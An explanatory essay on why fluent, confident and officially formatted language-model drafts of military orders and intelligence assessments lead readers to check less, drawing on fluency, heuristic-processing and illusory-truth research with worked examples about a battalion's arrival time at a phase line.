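# Fluency, confident tone and official formatting as cues that discourage checking

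## What the cues are and what checking a military draft involves

Few readers verify every statement in a document. They judge much of it by how easily it reads, how sure the writer sounds and how official it looks. A cue is a surface feature like these that a reader takes as a sign of accuracy. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce these cues whether or not the content is right. Military staffs now use such models to draft documents that units act on. Researchers have studied whether the cues lead people to believe more and check less.

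Take an invented case. A battalion has to drive 30 kilometres from its assembly area to Phase Line COBALT, a named line on the map that a headquarters uses to coordinate movement. At 20 kilometres an hour the drive takes 90 minutes. The planner wrongly allows 60, and the mistake could reach a reader in any of these forms:

- Rough notes: "2 bn off at 0300, COBALT by 0400 ish??"
- Fluent, confident prose: "The 2nd Battalion will leave its assembly area at 0300 and reach Phase Line COBALT at 0400."
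- A paragraph of an order: "3.c.(2) 2nd Bn. Depart AA HAWK 140300Z MAR; cross PL COBALT 140400Z MAR."

The notes, the prose and the order all contain the same half-hour error. Anyone reading the notes can see that the planner was guessing. The prose states the guess as fact, and the order adds a paragraph number and a date-time group (day, hour and month run together), though nobody has measured the route between versions.

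Fluency is the ease with which a text reads. Psychologists call the reader's feeling of ease processing fluency and the feeling of difficulty disfluency. A confident tone expresses certainty through flat statements, exact figures and few hedges, which are words or phrases such as "may" or "ish" that mark doubt. Official formatting includes numbered paragraphs, prescribed headings and abbreviations, classification markings and signature blocks. The three cues often occur together, but not always. The order paragraph above is slow reading for a civilian but quick reading for an operations officer, and an intelligence assessment can look official even when every conclusion is hedged. To find out which cue changes readers' behaviour, an experimenter has to vary each one separately.

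### How a language model writes a fluent falsehood

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these token probabilities: P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂), and so on. Training on a vast body of human writing adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the words people wrote.

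Nothing in that product refers to the map. The same grammar and document structure appear in millions of texts, so a model gets them right almost every time. The name of a phase line in one operation may appear in a single document, or in none that the model has processed. After "cross PL", a metal or a colour in capitals is a likely continuation, and COPPER reads as well as COBALT. Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, say that models make up facts that suit the context "without a notion of what is true or real."

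Developers reduce such errors by further training, and users reduce them by giving the model the relevant documents or a calculator. The remaining errors still appear in good prose. In an account for the Modern War Institute, three officers of a 101st Airborne Division brigade report that polished model output contained wrong unit names and invented control measures (named lines, areas or points on the map), although the staff had given an AI tool the division's order.

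### The operations order

An operations order is the standard document a headquarters uses to tell its units what to do. It has five paragraphs, and allied forces share this layout. NATO's *Formats for Orders and Designation of Timings, Locations and Boundaries* has separate templates for the warning order that precedes an operations order, the fragmentary order that amends it, and annexes on intelligence, fire support and engineering.

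1. Situation: the enemy, friendly forces, and any units attached or detached.
2. Mission: who does what, when, where and why.
3. Execution: the commander's intent, the scheme of manoeuvre, tasks for each subordinate unit and coordinating instructions.
4. Sustainment, or "service support" in older usage: supply, transport and medical care.
5. Command and signal: where the commanders will be, who succeeds them, and how units communicate.

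Staffs conventionally list their assumptions in a plan but leave them out of an order. Subordinates need clear instructions, so an order sounds certain even where its planners had doubts, and its tone is a poor guide to how well anyone worked out the figures. Its format was a better guide before models could fill in the headings without any planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Five Paragraph Order Training Tool Guide* treats the order as the final product of a planning process, and a reader who saw a complete one could reasonably infer that somebody had done the planning.

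Staffs review an order before the commander signs it. Marine Corps staffs first reconcile the order, checking that it and its annexes are consistent. They then conduct what Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk* describes as an external review, comparing the order with those of higher, adjacent and subordinate commanders. In the 101st Airborne brigade, section chiefs validated the model's output, and the officers recommend naming a validator for each class of product.

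These reviews catch different errors. A crosswalk should expose a phase line that the division never drew. The half-hour error at COBALT is harder to catch. If the staff has copied 0400 into every annex, the draft is internally consistent, and if the division's order sets no time for the line, a crosswalk won't reveal the mistake either. Someone then has to recalculate the time to find it.

### The intelligence product

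An intelligence product is a finished written assessment that an intelligence organisation issues in a standard form. In the United States the rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a product should present a clear main message up front. Longer assessments usually do this in a set of key judgments, a short list of the main conclusions. Analysts who express likelihood must draw on a fixed vocabulary, with a percentage range for each term:

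| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the logic that joins them, and is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst might write that a government will probably close a strait within six months, and then, in another sentence, that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one informant. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers would confuse them. This estimative language is a disciplined form of hedging,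 but a model can copy the format and write "we assess with moderate confidence" with no evidence to support the word "moderate".

Source descriptions let a reader judge the evidence behind an assessment. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* prescribes source reference citations, appended reference citations, source descriptors and source summary statements. Source reference citations are numbered endnotes. According to *Show Your Work*, from the research newsletter pangearesearch, an analyst should include them whenever a judgment depends on a source, as well as after direct citations. Descriptors cover matters such as a source's access, possible bias and the age of the information. A summary statement assesses the whole source base and identifies the most important sources.

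Before release, an analyst's managers and editors normally read the draft, and analysts in other offices comment on it. ODNI also requires each agency to evaluate its products against the analytic standards, and it runs periodic reviews across the agencies. An evaluator can check some of those standards by reading only the product, such as whether it uses an approved likelihood term. To check whether a cited report supports the judgment, though, the evaluator has to open the report.

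### How widely US forces use models for drafting

US forces use language models mainly through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Defense Department, now styled the War Department, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports that the portal had passed one million unique users by February 2026. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million were using generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He put the figure at the start of the second Trump administration at roughly 80,000.

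Other counts conflict with these. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June, three times Mazol's later figure for near-daily use. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than the all-time total Mazol had given two days earlier. Mazol at least separated people who had ever used the portal from near-daily users. By that count, more than half the workforce has tried it and about a sixth uses it nearly every day.

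Part of this use is drafting. The department introduced the portal to help with back-office functions and other tasks, according to Harper. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists procurement documents, internal reports and planning support among the intended uses. Army doctrine writers use the portal's tools to generate ideas, edit grammar and analyse reports, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's personnel section describes how a tool turned thousands of records into a detailed report on soldiers' pay problems.

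Orders and intelligence products are a smaller and less visible part of AI-assisted drafting. ChatGPT and Grok on the portal handle sensitive but unclassified information. According to a person familiar with OpenAI's military uses, most of the military's unclassified work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Many real orders and assessments are classified, and Mazol said the department would extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks. The user counts therefore show that the tools are common, but not how many of the drafts are orders. The 101st Airborne brigade produced three complete operations orders with AI help on an unclassified network at a training centre.

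### What a check consists of

Checking means comparing a statement with something outside the draft, such as the source, the map, the higher headquarters' order or a fresh calculation. Rereading the draft, however carefully, is not checking, and neither is giving the same paragraph to another model that has no access to the map or the order. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* recommends the portal's three model families as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". Disagreement between them would be a useful warning, but agreement would leave the half hour at COBALT unchecked unless one of the models had the route and worked out the time.

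To check a unit name, the checker looks it up in the task organization, which lists the units under each headquarters. In the U.S. Army format, this list is Annex A of the order. The checker also has to confirm that the draft places the unit under the right headquarters for the phase in question, because a real battalion may belong to another brigade during that phase.

A grid reference gives a point's position east and north within a lettered 100-kilometre square. If a drafter writes the easting 4512 as 5412, the reference is still valid in form, but the point moves nine kilometres. The error can't be seen from the digits alone, so the checker plots the point and looks for the bridge or hill that the order describes.

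To check a travel time, the checker measures the route along the road and divides by a realistic speed for those vehicles on that ground. The length of the column also matters. If the battalion is five kilometres long, its last vehicle crosses COBALT 15 minutes after its first, so the checker needs to know which vehicle's crossing the order refers to.

To check a sourced claim, the checker first finds out whether the source exists. The checker then reads the cited passage and compares the strength of its wording with the draft's, since "possible" in a field report can become "likely" in an assessment. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for sourcing that lets readers discover and retrieve the originals. Readers without access to the originals have to rely on the draft's own description of them.

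### Belief, trust, error detection and checking

Studies of these cues measure four outcomes, and a result for one need not hold for another. Belief is accepting a statement as true, which experimenters usually measure with a rating scale. Trust is how expert and honest a reader thinks the author or tool is, and how far the reader would rely on it. Error detection is noticing that a statement is wrong. Checking is an action, which researchers can record by logging whether a participant opened the source.

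Believing a statement, trusting the tool that wrote it, checking it and detecting an error in it are separate things. Suppose a draft wrongly says that the battalion will reach COBALT at 0400. One officer may believe it without having any view of the tool. Another may distrust the tool on principle and still miss the error. A third, who has driven the road, may see without a map that an hour is too short for the trip. A fourth may check the map but miss the error by measuring in a straight line instead of along the road. An experiment in which people give fluent statements higher truth ratings therefore does not show whether they would check those statements less often.

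### Sensitivity and response bias

Error detection needs one more distinction. A reader who flags every sentence as wrong catches every error, so the number of errors caught is a poor measure of skill by itself. Psychologists also count false alarms, the correct statements that a reader flags. From the two rates they work out sensitivity, which is how well the reader tells wrong statements from right ones, and response bias, which is how ready the reader is to call anything wrong. Suppose that three readers go through a draft of 100 statements, 20 of them wrong:

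| Reader | Hits (of 20 wrong) | False alarms (of 80 right) | Sensitivity, d′ | Bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (60%) | 8 (10%) | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 18 (90%) | 32 (40%) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 18 (90%) | 8 (10%) | 2.6 | 0 |

The standard formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag.

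B catches six more errors than A because B is more suspicious, but B is no better at telling wrong from right. C catches 18 errors, as B does, but is better at telling wrong from right. If a study reports only hits, we cannot distinguish B from C. Similarly, if readers catch fewer errors in a polished draft, the polish may have made the errors harder to see or made readers less willing to object. A warning might overcome that reluctance without making the errors easier to see.

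B's flags take a staff more time to check than C's. If the staff checks every flag against the map or the higher order, B requires 50 checks, 32 of which find no error, while C requires 26 to find the same 18 errors.

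## Theories of why ease, confidence and form are taken as signs of truth

Checking takes time, so readers need some way of choosing which statements to check. Theories differ on why they rely on surface cues to decide. One is that people have learned from experience that text that is easy to read is usually true. Another is that they stop making an effort once they feel sure enough. Two narrower theories are that readers trust confident speakers because those speakers have something to lose if they are wrong, and trust complete, correctly formatted documents because these used to be hard to produce without doing the work behind them.

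### Ease as a learned cue

Readers often can't tell from a sentence whether its claim is true, but they can feel how smoothly it reads. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people use this feeling to judge truth because they have learned that statements that read smoothly tend to be true. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe fluency as a proximal cue, meaning something people can observe directly and use to judge something they can't.

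*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) lists several sources of ease: earlier exposure to a statement, a structure the reader already knows, and perceptual features such as strong contrast between print and background. In their view, readers feel the overall ease but can't tell which source produced it. An officer who has read hundreds of five-paragraph orders might therefore find a new one easy to read because of its layout but attribute the ease to its content. This example is conjecture, since Reber and Unkelbach found little research on whether a familiar structure makes a statement seem truer.

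They also defend the habit. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has met before, and they assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. Under this assumption, P(true | fluent) = P(true), so a fluent statement is more likely true than false if most of the statements the person meets are true.

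Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to think that most statements people encounter are true. A pyramid's height has one correct figure and any number of wrong ones, so the correct figure should turn up more often than any particular wrong one. People also mostly say what they believe. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions, where people repeat false claims on purpose.

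Reber and Unkelbach hold this defence to a low standard, which is doing better than a coin toss. In their illustration, 90 of 100 fluent statements are true, and readers call 60% of the statements true, whether or not they are. Those readers are right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, but a reader who called every statement true would be right 90% of the time. If true and false statements are equally fluent, ease can't help anyone pick out the false ones. Someone deciding what to check needs to know how much more often errors occur in rough text than in smooth text, and how much harm a missed error would do.

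### What polish is worth before and after a model

As an invented example, suppose a staff handles 1,000 statements, of which 80% are right. Call a statement "polished" if it is fluent, confident and correctly formatted. Before the staff has a language model, 80% of the right statements and 30% of the wrong ones are polished, because people who have worked out an answer tend to write it up better. Once the staff has the model, 98% of both are polished.

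| Statements | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, polished | 640 | 60 | 91.4% |
| Before the model, rough | 160 | 140 | 53.3% |
| After the model, polished | 784 | 196 | 80% |
| After the model, rough | 16 | 4 | 80% |

By Bayes' theorem, the first figure, the probability that a polished statement is right, is 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 91.4%. Polish was good evidence because right statements were 2.7 times as likely to have it as wrong ones. Once the model polishes right and wrong statements at the same rate, that ratio is 1, and the probability that a statement is right is the 80% base rate whether it is polished or rough.

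Suppose that a check takes 6 minutes and always finds an error if there is one, while a missed error wastes 60 minutes. Checking then saves time on average when the risk of error is above 10% (6/60). A reader who still applies the old rule estimates an 8.6% risk in a polished statement, expects to lose only 5.1 minutes by skipping the check, and skips it. The true risk is 20%, so the expected loss is actually 12 minutes.

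The total cost of each policy, in hours per 1,000 statements, counts both the checks and the missed errors:

| Policy | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 200 | 200 |
| Check everything | 100 | 100 |
| Check only rough statements | 90 | 198 |

Relying on polish was the best of these policies before the model, when it saved ten hours compared with checking everything, but now it is almost as bad as never checking.

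The result depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If it wastes more than 70 minutes, checking is worthwhile even at the old 8.6% risk, and if it wastes less than 30, checking isn't worthwhile even at 20%. The outdated rule leads to a wrong decision only between those figures. A battalion reaching Phase Line COBALT half an hour late could easily waste more than 70 minutes, so a staff should have been recalculating the arrival time before it had a model. The result also depends on the error rate staying at 20% with the model. If the model cut the rate below 10%, skipping the check would be right again, though nobody could tell that from how polished its output looked.

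Relying on polish is reasonable by Reber and Unkelbach's standard in both halves of the example, because 91.4% and 80% are both above 50%. But their formula treats believing a false statement and doubting a true one as equally bad. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to do a check, a reader needs to be 90% sure of a statement before leaving it unchecked.

### How fast readers relearn

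If people learned to link ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this by having participants judge simple statements, such as "A day has 24 h.", and telling them whether they were right. One group saw the true statements in high-contrast colours and the false ones in low-contrast colours, and another group saw the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure statements without feedback. The first group more often called the easy-to-read statements true, and the second group the hard-to-read ones. The second group's training also affected how they judged repeated statements, as they tended to call new statements true and familiar ones false.

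Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people don't interpret this ease automatically. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* supports this conclusion with evidence that repeating a statement could make it seem truer, but could also make it seem more like fake news.

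Later work found limits to this flexibility. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) gave 45 students 60 feedback trials that linked ease of processing with falsehood. In the test, students who had trained on colour contrast reversed the usual pattern, calling 51% of low-contrast statements true and about 46% of high-contrast ones. Students who had trained on repetition still called more repeated statements true (62%) than new ones (54%).

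In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues trained students on contrast and then varied contrast and repetition together. The 21 students with reversed training called 69% of low-contrast statements true, against 62% of high-contrast ones, but the gap between repeated and new statements was larger (74% against 57%). Silva and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of meeting true statements repeatedly outweighs one training session. If a staff copies the wrong time, 0400, into every annex of an order, even a reader who has learned to distrust neat presentation may therefore believe it.

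*When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) tracked people as they learned whether to treat clear print as a sign of truth. Participants judged obscure statements, all of them true, printed in clear or faint colours. One group received feedback that made clear print a perfect sign of truth, and the other received feedback that made clarity unrelated to truth. The study measured the share of judgments that followed the rule "clear means true, faint means false", with 50% indicating no reliance on the rule.

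In the first experiment, which had 88 students, those with supportive feedback went from 52% over the first 28 statements to 58% over the next 28, while those with unsupportive feedback stayed slightly below 50%. In another experiment, 70 students judged 60 statements with feedback and then 30 without it. On those last 30, reliance was 62% after supportive feedback and 53% after unsupportive feedback. The effect of feedback also transferred from faint colours to cramped, upside-down text.

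These results show people learning to use a cue within a few dozen trials, but the evidence that they unlearn one is weaker. As Scholl and colleagues acknowledge, participants with unsupportive feedback may have dropped the rule or may never have had a reason to adopt it. Their last experiment, with 43 students, comes closest to showing unlearning, because reliance on the cue fell from 52% to 45% under unsupportive feedback. However, supportive feedback produced no learning in that experiment. Almost none of the students could say what they had been doing. Nobody in the group with supportive feedback mentioned readability, and only one student in the other group had wondered about it.

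A staff officer would probably relearn more slowly than these students, who got feedback after every statement. In the worked example, suppose a reader is undecided between an 8.6% and a 20% error rate for polished statements. If the true rate is 20%, it takes about 37 random checks before the evidence typically favours 20% by ten to one, which is nearly four hours of work at 6 minutes per check. A reader who doesn't check polished statements gets this evidence only when a missed error causes visible trouble.

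### Feeling sure enough to stop

In the psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a reader judges a message either by working through its arguments (systematic processing) or, with less effort, by applying a simple rule to an easily noticed cue (heuristic processing). Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give examples of such rules, including "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength".

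In this model, two principles determine which kind of processing people use. They prefer less effort to more, and they want a certain degree of confidence in their judgment, called the sufficiency threshold. If a quick rule gives them enough confidence, they stop. Otherwise, they read carefully until they reach the threshold or run out of time or ability.

In the worked example, the reader needs to be 90% sure. Before the language model was introduced, a polished statement made the reader 91.4% sure, so the reader stopped checking. A rough statement made the reader only 53.3% sure, leaving a wide gap between actual and needed confidence. With the language model in use, a polished statement justifies only 80% confidence, but effort depends on how sure readers feel, and a reader with the old habit still feels 91.4% sure. Staffs can widen the gap by making readers less sure, for instance by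 reporting recent errors, or by making them want to be surer. Neither will help an exhausted officer with ten minutes left, because the theory predicts careful work only from people who are able to do it.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues*, tested the effect of motivation in a study of 207 undergraduates. Each read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as moving to a three-term year. Some expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the proposal they had read about changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of the administrator's likability. Among the others, opinion change depended on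 the administrator's likability and not on the number of arguments.

Even motivated readers can be influenced by the cue. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment on an imaginary answering machine, the XT-100, in which the product description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected testing magazine, or a Kmart sales pamphlet. When the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak, readers who thought their decision important judged the machine largely on the arguments. When the arguments were mixed, such readers thought hard but interpreted them in light of the source. Military drafts often contain mixed evidence, especially in intelligence, so an officer who reads a polished draft carefully could end up finding good reasons for what it already says.

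Maheswaran and Chaiken found in 1991 that people with an unimportant task processed a message carefully only when its parts conflicted. This suggests that a glaring mistake in a polished order might prompt an unmotivated reader to examine the rest, but an order whose errors all look plausible would not.

Systematic processing means reading a message carefully, which is different from checking it against an outside source. Chaiken's participants had only the interview, and participants in the fluency experiments had only the statements. Applying the model to checking also requires assuming that readers who still feel unsure after careful reading will consult an outside source.

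### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's certainty as a sign of accuracy. It works when speakers know roughly how good their information is and say so. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (2013), on eyewitness testimony, describes confidence as a "useful but imperfect indicator of truth" and warns that witnesses make high-confidence errors even under favourable conditions.

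A confident speaker also risks losing credibility if an error comes to light. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses whose testimony contained an error. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants at first believed a confident witness to a car accident more than an unsure one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more credible.

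Both witnesses had made a mistake, so accuracy alone can't explain the switch. The witnesses differed in calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. In 2008 MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reported two more experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. They concluded that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about a witness's calibration, and then judge the witness by that instead.

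Calibrated wording also saves checking time. Suppose two drafts each contain ten statements, two of which are wrong. One draft states all ten flatly, while the other hedges three, including both errors. At 6 minutes a check, a reader who checks only the hedged statements finds both errors in 18 minutes. A reader of the flat draft can't tell which statements to check first, and checking all ten takes an hour. Hedging saves no time if the model hedges at random.

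The theory predicts that readers will leave confident statements unchecked until they discover an error, and will then distrust the source more than if it had hedged. This loss of trust requires readers to know both that there was an error and who made it. Participants in the witness experiments learned both at once. An order goes out under a commander's name after several sections have worked on it, so its readers may blame a hurried staff officer for a model's mistake and go on trusting the model. Orders are also written by convention to sound certain throughout, so readers cannot compare a source's confident statements with its doubtful ones.

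### Form as a sign that people did the work

Economists call a signal costly when faking it would take more effort or resources than the deception is worth to a dishonest sender. That difficulty makes the signal informative. By this argument, a complete order was a sign of planning as long as faking one took nearly as much work as producing a real one.

Suppose planning an operation takes ten hours and writing up the plan takes two. A staff that skipped the planning would still have to invent tasks, timings and annexes that fitted together, so producing the fake order might take nine hours in total. That would save three hours out of twelve, which is hardly worth the risk of disgrace. If a model can write any order in 15 minutes, with or without a plan behind it, skipping the planning saves the full ten hours. This is why the share of wrong statements that are polished could jump from 30%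 to 98% in the worked example.

The argument explains why form used to be informative, but it doesn't establish whether readers rely on form for that reason. Chaiken and Ledgerwood list a similar rule, "argument length equals argument strength." Length also used to take effort, but people could follow that rule without thinking about the writer's effort.

If readers do reason this way, they skip the check because they believe someone has already made it. This belief is about the staff's work, so a reader could hold it even while finding the order tedious to read. Readers who hold it should also respond to signs of that work that are still hard to fake. For example, "Sgt Ruiz drove this route on 12 March in 94 minutes" puts a named person's reputation behind the figure and gives the reader someone to ask.

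### Where the theories disagree

The theories are partly compatible. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that people learn rules such as "if expert, then correct" from experience, so readers could learn the rule this way, and whether they stop there could depend on their sufficiency threshold. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) rejected the division into two kinds of processing and argued that cues and arguments persuade by the same route, as evidence for a conclusion. On their view, polish is also evidence, and readers use it often because it is easy to take in.

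Learning alone does not explain the effect of motivation. Chaiken's students had no feedback and no chance to learn anything new about likable administrators, yet those who expected a discussion gave likability no weight. This result favours a theory with a threshold. It also suggests that telling officers the consequences of an error could change how carefully they read, even if they still associate polish with accuracy.

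The speed of relearning also differed. In the witness experiments, one exposed error was enough to reverse people's preference. In the experiments by Scholl and colleagues, dozens of trials changed people's reliance on clear print by a few percentage points. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason for the gap is that people knew which witness had made the mistake and how sure that witness had sounded, whereas hardly anyone noticed that readability was affecting their answers. If so, telling staff "the model stated this wrong time as a fact" should teach them faster than returning a corrected draft.

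Telling readers that a model produced the formatting should matter most if they treat form as a sign of work, because it removes their reason for trusting the form. It could also weaken the effect of ease. Scholl and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people stopped relying on a feeling of ease once they had another explanation for it. Readers may also ignore a weak feeling when they have more explicit information. In one experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants used information about the source's expertise and disregarded pictures that should have made the statements easier to process.

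The theories also differ on what happens when every draft is polished. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, emphasise that ease affects judgments mainly by comparison, and Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which it had the most effect when it was unexpected. Staff who read only polished drafts may therefore stop treating polish as a sign of truth, but they wouldn't necessarily check more. In Chaiken's model, people make more effort only if they feel less sure than they want to be, and officers who have not yet found an error in a polished draft may already feel sure enough.

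## Laboratory experiments on ease of reading, belief and error detection

Psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read, and whether difficult text makes people more careful, so that they catch errors they would otherwise miss. The two claims need separate evidence, because someone could find clear print more convincing without becoming more careful when print is faint.

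### Clear print and belief

*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on ease of reading and belief. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to see against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged more of the highly visible statements to be true. Colour has nothing to do with geography or with how often anyone has met a statement before, so Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects belief by itself. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average).

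Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect of print contrast on truth judgments. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke. In that experiment, statements had seemed truer when clear print unexpectedly followed a run of faint print. Aktepe and Heck's participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they rated those statements no truer, even when the clear print was unexpected. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought. Their result also counts against the idea that ease of reading affects truth judgments mainly by comparison with what came just before, at least where the ease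 comes from print.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, did find an effect of contrast, but a much smaller one than the effect of repetition. Their participants first rated how interesting some trivia statements were. They then saw paraphrases of those statements mixed with new ones, half in strong contrast to the background and half in very weak contrast. In the first experiment, which had 264 participants, half the participants rated truth and the rest rated how pretty each statement looked. In the second, 102 people made both kinds of judgment and learned which one to make only after the statement had disappeared. These were the average truth ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6:

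| Experiment | Repeated | New | High contrast | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.52 | 4.09 | 4.36 | 4.26 |
| Second | 4.61 | 3.79 | 4.32 | 4.08 |

Repetition added 0.43 points to truth ratings in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second, while contrast added 0.10 and 0.24. The difference in contrast was probably large enough to matter, because it raised ratings of prettiness by at least a full point, while repetition barely changed them. Vogel and colleagues infer that people can distinguish between kinds of ease and give most weight to the kind that seems relevant. If they are right, legible type does little for a draft's credibility. Nearly all office documents are legible anyway, so contrast is unlikely to explain why a reader believes one and doubts another.

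### Repetition and belief

There is far more evidence on repetition. In the usual experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of each statement in a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. The illusory truth effect is how much higher they rate the repeated statements than the new ones.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies, which had 31,184 participants in total. To compare studies that used different rating scales, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight adjustment for small samples. The overall estimate was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings on a six-point scale have a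 standard deviation of 1.5, a g of 0.37 means that one earlier reading raises the average rating by a little over half a point.

Before correction, the estimate was 0.57, according to Ye and colleagues' *Supplementary Information*. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a pattern that arises when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The correction estimates the effect without that distortion, but it works less well when studies differ as much as these did. Ye and colleagues also had concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. But the studies with a low risk of bias did not give reliably different results, and an effect of this size is hard to explain by selective publication alone.

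Repetition raised belief in true statements (g = 0.46) and false ones (0.33), and Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two effects. Rewording a statement didn't remove the effect. The estimated effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for plain statements (0.41), perhaps because researchers had not chosen the headlines to be hard to judge, or because the look of a social media post makes people wary.

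The estimate of 0.37 is the effect of a single earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues left out experiments in which people met a statement several times before judging it. An order that gives the same crossing time in the main text and four annexes repeats it more often than the estimate covers. In almost all the studies, each person rated a mix of repeated and new statements. Only five of the 366 effect sizes came from comparing a group that saw only repeated statements with a group that saw only new ones. The estimate from those five was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the effect persists when people see only one kind of statement.

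### Why repetition costs a reader errors

If repetition raises belief in true and false statements alike, it changes a reader's response bias but not their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell true statements from false ones. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* partially supports this. It applies a diffusion model, which uses people's answers and response times to separate a lean towards one answer from the speed at which they gather evidence for it. Repetition increased the lean towards "true". It did not affect how people gathered evidence when the analysis covered only the time spent answering, but when the analysis also included reading time, repetition made people gather evidence for "true" faster.

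A shift in bias can substantially reduce the number of errors a staff catches. Reader A from the earlier example catches 12 of 20 errors and raises 8 false alarms. If having read every statement once before made each one seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, and A still flagged everything below the same level of plausibility, A would catch about 9 errors and raise about 4 false alarms. Sensitivity, d′, would still be 1.5, but the bias measure c would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With a shift of 0.13, the size of Reber and Schwarz's contrast effect, A would miss only about one more error. These figures assume that truth ratings translate directly into flags, which the experiments did not test.

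Knowledge may offer some protection against repeated claims. Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in people who knew better, and proposed a model in which ease of processing dominates. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) tested that model in two new experiments on 324 people, and the results favoured an alternative in which knowledge comes first. If so, repeating 0400 would be less likely to mislead an officer who has driven the road to Phase Line COBALT than one who has only seen the road on a map.

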